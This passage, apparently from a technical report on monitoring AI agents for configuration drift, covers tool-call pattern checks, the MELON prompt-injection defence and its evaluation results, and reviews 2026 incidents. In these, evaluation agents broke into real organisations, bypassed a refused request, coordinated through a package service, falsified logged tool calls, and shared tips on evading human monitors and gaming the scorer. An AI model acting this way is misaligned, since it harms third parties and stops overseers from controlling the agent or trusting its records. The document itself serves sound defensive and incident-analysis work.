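A test can also load settings that differ from the live agent's. In *Eval-Prod Drift*, Pan recommends running 20 to 50 fixed cases against both the test and live agents and investigating any difference. Pan offers no data on how well this works, and 50 clean runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The comparison could still catch an obvious mismatch, such as a missing tool. The invoice company would need a dummy supplier so that the live tests did not create real payments.

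### Patterns of calls

Exact comparison produces many differences, so a program can compare patterns instead. It counts how often each tool follows another in ordinary runs and looks for transitions that have never occurred before. Forrest and colleagues used a similar method for system calls.

grcwarlock's *agent-cfi*, an open-source program, shows what such rules look like. It builds a graph of transitions from test runs of the approved version, then repeats the tests after each proposed change. In the sample settings, a new transition fails the check. A shift of more than 30 percentage points in the share of an existing transition produces a warning, as does a transition that disappears. The project publishes no detection or false-alarm rates, so it illustrates the method without showing that it works.

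In the 19 November trace, these rules would flag the steps from `draft_payment` to `search_web` and from `search_web` to `find_invoice`. They would miss the unapproved €6,400 draft and the payment to the wrong account, because both drafts followed a ledger lookup, as drafts normally do. agent-cfi has a separate rule for data from untrusted sources, which could catch the wrong account if the trace recorded that the account number came from an email.

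The 30-point threshold also works poorly with few runs. If the agent used a tool three times in testing, one different next step changes the share by 33 points. A large baseline makes this less likely and captures more rare but legitimate transitions.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. An agent that runs every hour completes 720 runs in 30 days. If a legitimate transition occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it is 37% over 100 runs but less than 0.1% over 720.

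A month of traces still won't include work that the agent does only at the end of the year. The traces may also include bad behavior that would then count as normal, so the company should check them against its policy before using them as a baseline. The agent is already working during that month, so the company has to rely on its fixed rules for that time.

### Running the agent without the user's request

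A re-run can also help show why an agent made a call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) uses one to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. If the agent makes the same call when re-run without the user's request, that text probably caused the call.

MELON does this while the agent works:

1. After each tool result, the agent proposes its next call as usual.
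2. In a second, masked run, the model receives the tool results collected so far, but a neutral instruction to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain replaces the user's request.
3. The program stores any tool calls from the masked run.
4. It compares the agent's proposed call with all the stored calls, using a model that scores how similar their meanings are.
5. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent before the call runs.

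Storing the calls matters because the agent often follows the attacker's instruction earlier in the masked run than in the ordinary run, where it still has the user's task to do.

Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit also used:

| Model | Successful attacks without MELON | With MELON | Harmless tasks completed without MELON | With MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
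| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. It checks only tool calls, and of 66 attacks that it missed, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written reply, for example by recommending that the user buy something expensive.

MELON did worse in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including MELON, and got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested MELON on questions about documents that contained hidden instructions. MELON kept the attack success rate low only by discarding the text needed for the answer, and accuracy fell to 9.80% on ordinary documents and 0.86% on longer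 ones. The test did not cover tool calls, but it suggests that a defence can lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from doing its job.

MELON also raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine cases, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. The invoice agent does similar work. A genuine invoice says "please pay €700", so the masked run might draft the same payment and cause MELON to stop legitimate work. Comparing the account with the ledger would be a more reliable check.

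After an incident, the company can also test whether one passage prompted the agent's action by removing that passage and re-running the agent with everything else unchanged. Suppose an investigator suspects that the new bank details in the email about invoice 2241 prompted the web search on 19 November. The investigator restores the original configuration, including the search tool, and re-runs the agent 20 times with the original email and 20 times with the bank details removed.

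The runs with the original email are the control, because some of them would differ from the November trace by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control to test whether replacing one action would have prevented a failure. It replays both the original action and the replacement, and lets the agent continue five times from each. If the invoice agent searched the web in 12 of the 20 control runs and only 2 of the 20 edited runs, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about once in 900 such tests. The investigator could then reasonably conclude that the passage makes a search more likely, although the agent sometimes searches without it.

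## What configuration errors and trace reviews showed in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents broke into the computers of real organisations while AI companies were training or testing them. Three cases show how far configuration checks and traces can reach:

| | Anthropic's evaluations | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer assumed | No internet access | Agents cut off from the internet and from one another | Not stated |
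| What was in place | Live internet access | A shared service through which agents could reach both | Access to a live government website |
| First intrusion | April, for the earliest case | 11 July | 18 June |
| Developer learned of it | 24 July | 20 July | Mid-August |
| Developer told the victim | 27 July | 20 July | 10 September |

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines, which belonged to Irregular, an evaluation partner, did have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of the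 error until July.

In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the agent then used. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

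A hash of the prompt would have matched its baseline throughout. The prompt said "No internet access" but didn't control the network. To find the error, someone had to try to reach an outside address from the test machine. Anthropic says careful checks of every internet path before the evaluations would have helped. The invoice company could make the same mistake if its baseline said the agent could open only the invoices mailbox, without anyone testing it. An engineer should log in with the agent's account and try to open the payroll mailbox.

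The traces had contained evidence of the intrusions all along. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the six runs among 141,006. An April run had therefore gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model had written in its reasoning that the target was real and then carried on. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

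Anthropic doesn't give a date for each incident, say when the error began or explain how it searched so many transcripts. Nobody can estimate how many intrusions the search missed without checking the runs it passed over.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During an evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, describes the evaluation's intended configuration. Each run had its own isolated container, and agents installed any software they needed through an internal package service instead of the internet. Many runs shared one set of credentials for this service.

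The agents used the package service to leave messages for one another. They also used it to reach the internet through previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI was mistaken about what its own configuration allowed, so an accurate baseline would have contained the same weakness. Comparing the configuration with the baseline could have helped later, once the agents had changed the package service. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts, and over the next few days they installed plugins that let them run commands. Responders found an unauthorized account and the plugins on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the service unavailable. A daily comparison of administrator accounts with an approved list might have found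 the change about eight days sooner. The check might also have failed, since agents with administrator access could have interfered with it.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
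| 5 July | An alert followed the package service's failure | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. To solve that problem, the company needed a rule for who could stop a run and when they had to, rather than more alerts.

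Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, a separate attack from the one on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later.

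The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. During its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company had made the connection from its records alone.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial AI providers' safeguards hindered the investigation because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Other companies should check before an incident whether the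 model they plan to use will process such logs.

### METR's review of the agents' records

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the traces. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

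The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later added a broader set covering the agents that used the main message board. To check how complete the collection was, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the run each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts still lacked some activity, partly because containers had restarted, so the researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

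In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified a recorded tool call so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. Every case METR found was a small test, but its search missed at least one agent that had done this, and more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. Policy replay on such a trace would evaluate a call that never happened, which is a reason to write the log from outside any machine the agent can control.

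OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered results in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. These statements may refer to different logs, though neither report makes this clear. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

The reports also differ on why the agents attacked, even though both organisations had detailed traces that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and already knew how to produce the answers.

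The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

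OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and safeguards. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the May warnings and the staff's response.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The government agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and spending. The website rejected an agent's request for information, and the agent found another way to get files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Australian ministers said the website held only aggregated statistics.

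BOL News doesn't say what internet access the training run was supposed to have. If OpenAI had approved access to public websites, the configuration may have been as intended, and only the agent's actions would show the violation. A policy rule could flag an agent that is refused data and then gets it another way, if the trace includes refused requests.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, about two months after it happened. OpenAI came across it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It then waited almost four weeks before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early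 findings sooner.

The agency was also slow to respond. It read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Its own systems had not detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the official inquiry would examine why.

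Outsiders sometimes find an agent's activity without access to its traces. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, on a largely dormant German programming wiki. The group attributed more than 15,000 edits over about two months to AI agents that were swapping tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so the names alone are weak evidence of who ran the agents, but the wiki's public edits preserved what the accounts had written.

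### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour under conditions it had chosen. Its *Incident Report* says it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI calls the agents' actions unsanctioned, but without such instructions, whether they were unauthorized tool calls depends on AISI's own written rules.

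Agents attempted two hacking challenges 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking the models would also require the number of runs each one made.

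The 10 runs make up 8% of the total, but this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. Anthropic counted successful intrusions, while AISI also counted failed attempts. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, all the attempts failed and caused no known harm, so AISI's count would be zero by Anthropic's measure. The 8% is also not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, where they usually have narrower tasks and more safeguards.

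Internet access was part of AISI's approved configuration, so comparing that setting with a baseline would not have raised an alarm. Staff instead noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems on 28 July, and Cyber Daily reports that they began an investigation within an hour. The earliest actions could have gone unnoticed for three days at most, compared with months at Anthropic. AISI's staff may have been unusually alert because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier.

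### Would a drift detector have prevented the incidents?

None of these cases tested a drift detector, so any claim that one would have prevented them is conjecture. For example, a check of administrator accounts might have raised an alert at OpenAI in June, but staff had already chosen to continue the evaluation after an alert on 27 June.

The developers make similar claims about other safeguards. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it expanded this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Its new procedure does address the failure of 27 June, because staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

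OpenAI also had a second model review recorded actions from the attack, much as in policy replay. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but OpenAI does not report how often it would flag harmless work. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its agents' behaviour, but reports no test of this.

OpenAI also reran the models with the system prompt and surrounding software from its Codex product. With this configuration, their tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls this result preliminary and doesn't report the number of runs. The result suggests that instructions and software strongly affect what an agent does, but it doesn't show whether a program would have detected a change in either.

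To test a drift detector on these incidents, researchers would need the approved configurations, regular snapshots from before each intrusion and a large set of harmless changes. They would also have to finalize the detector's rules before learning which changes mattered.
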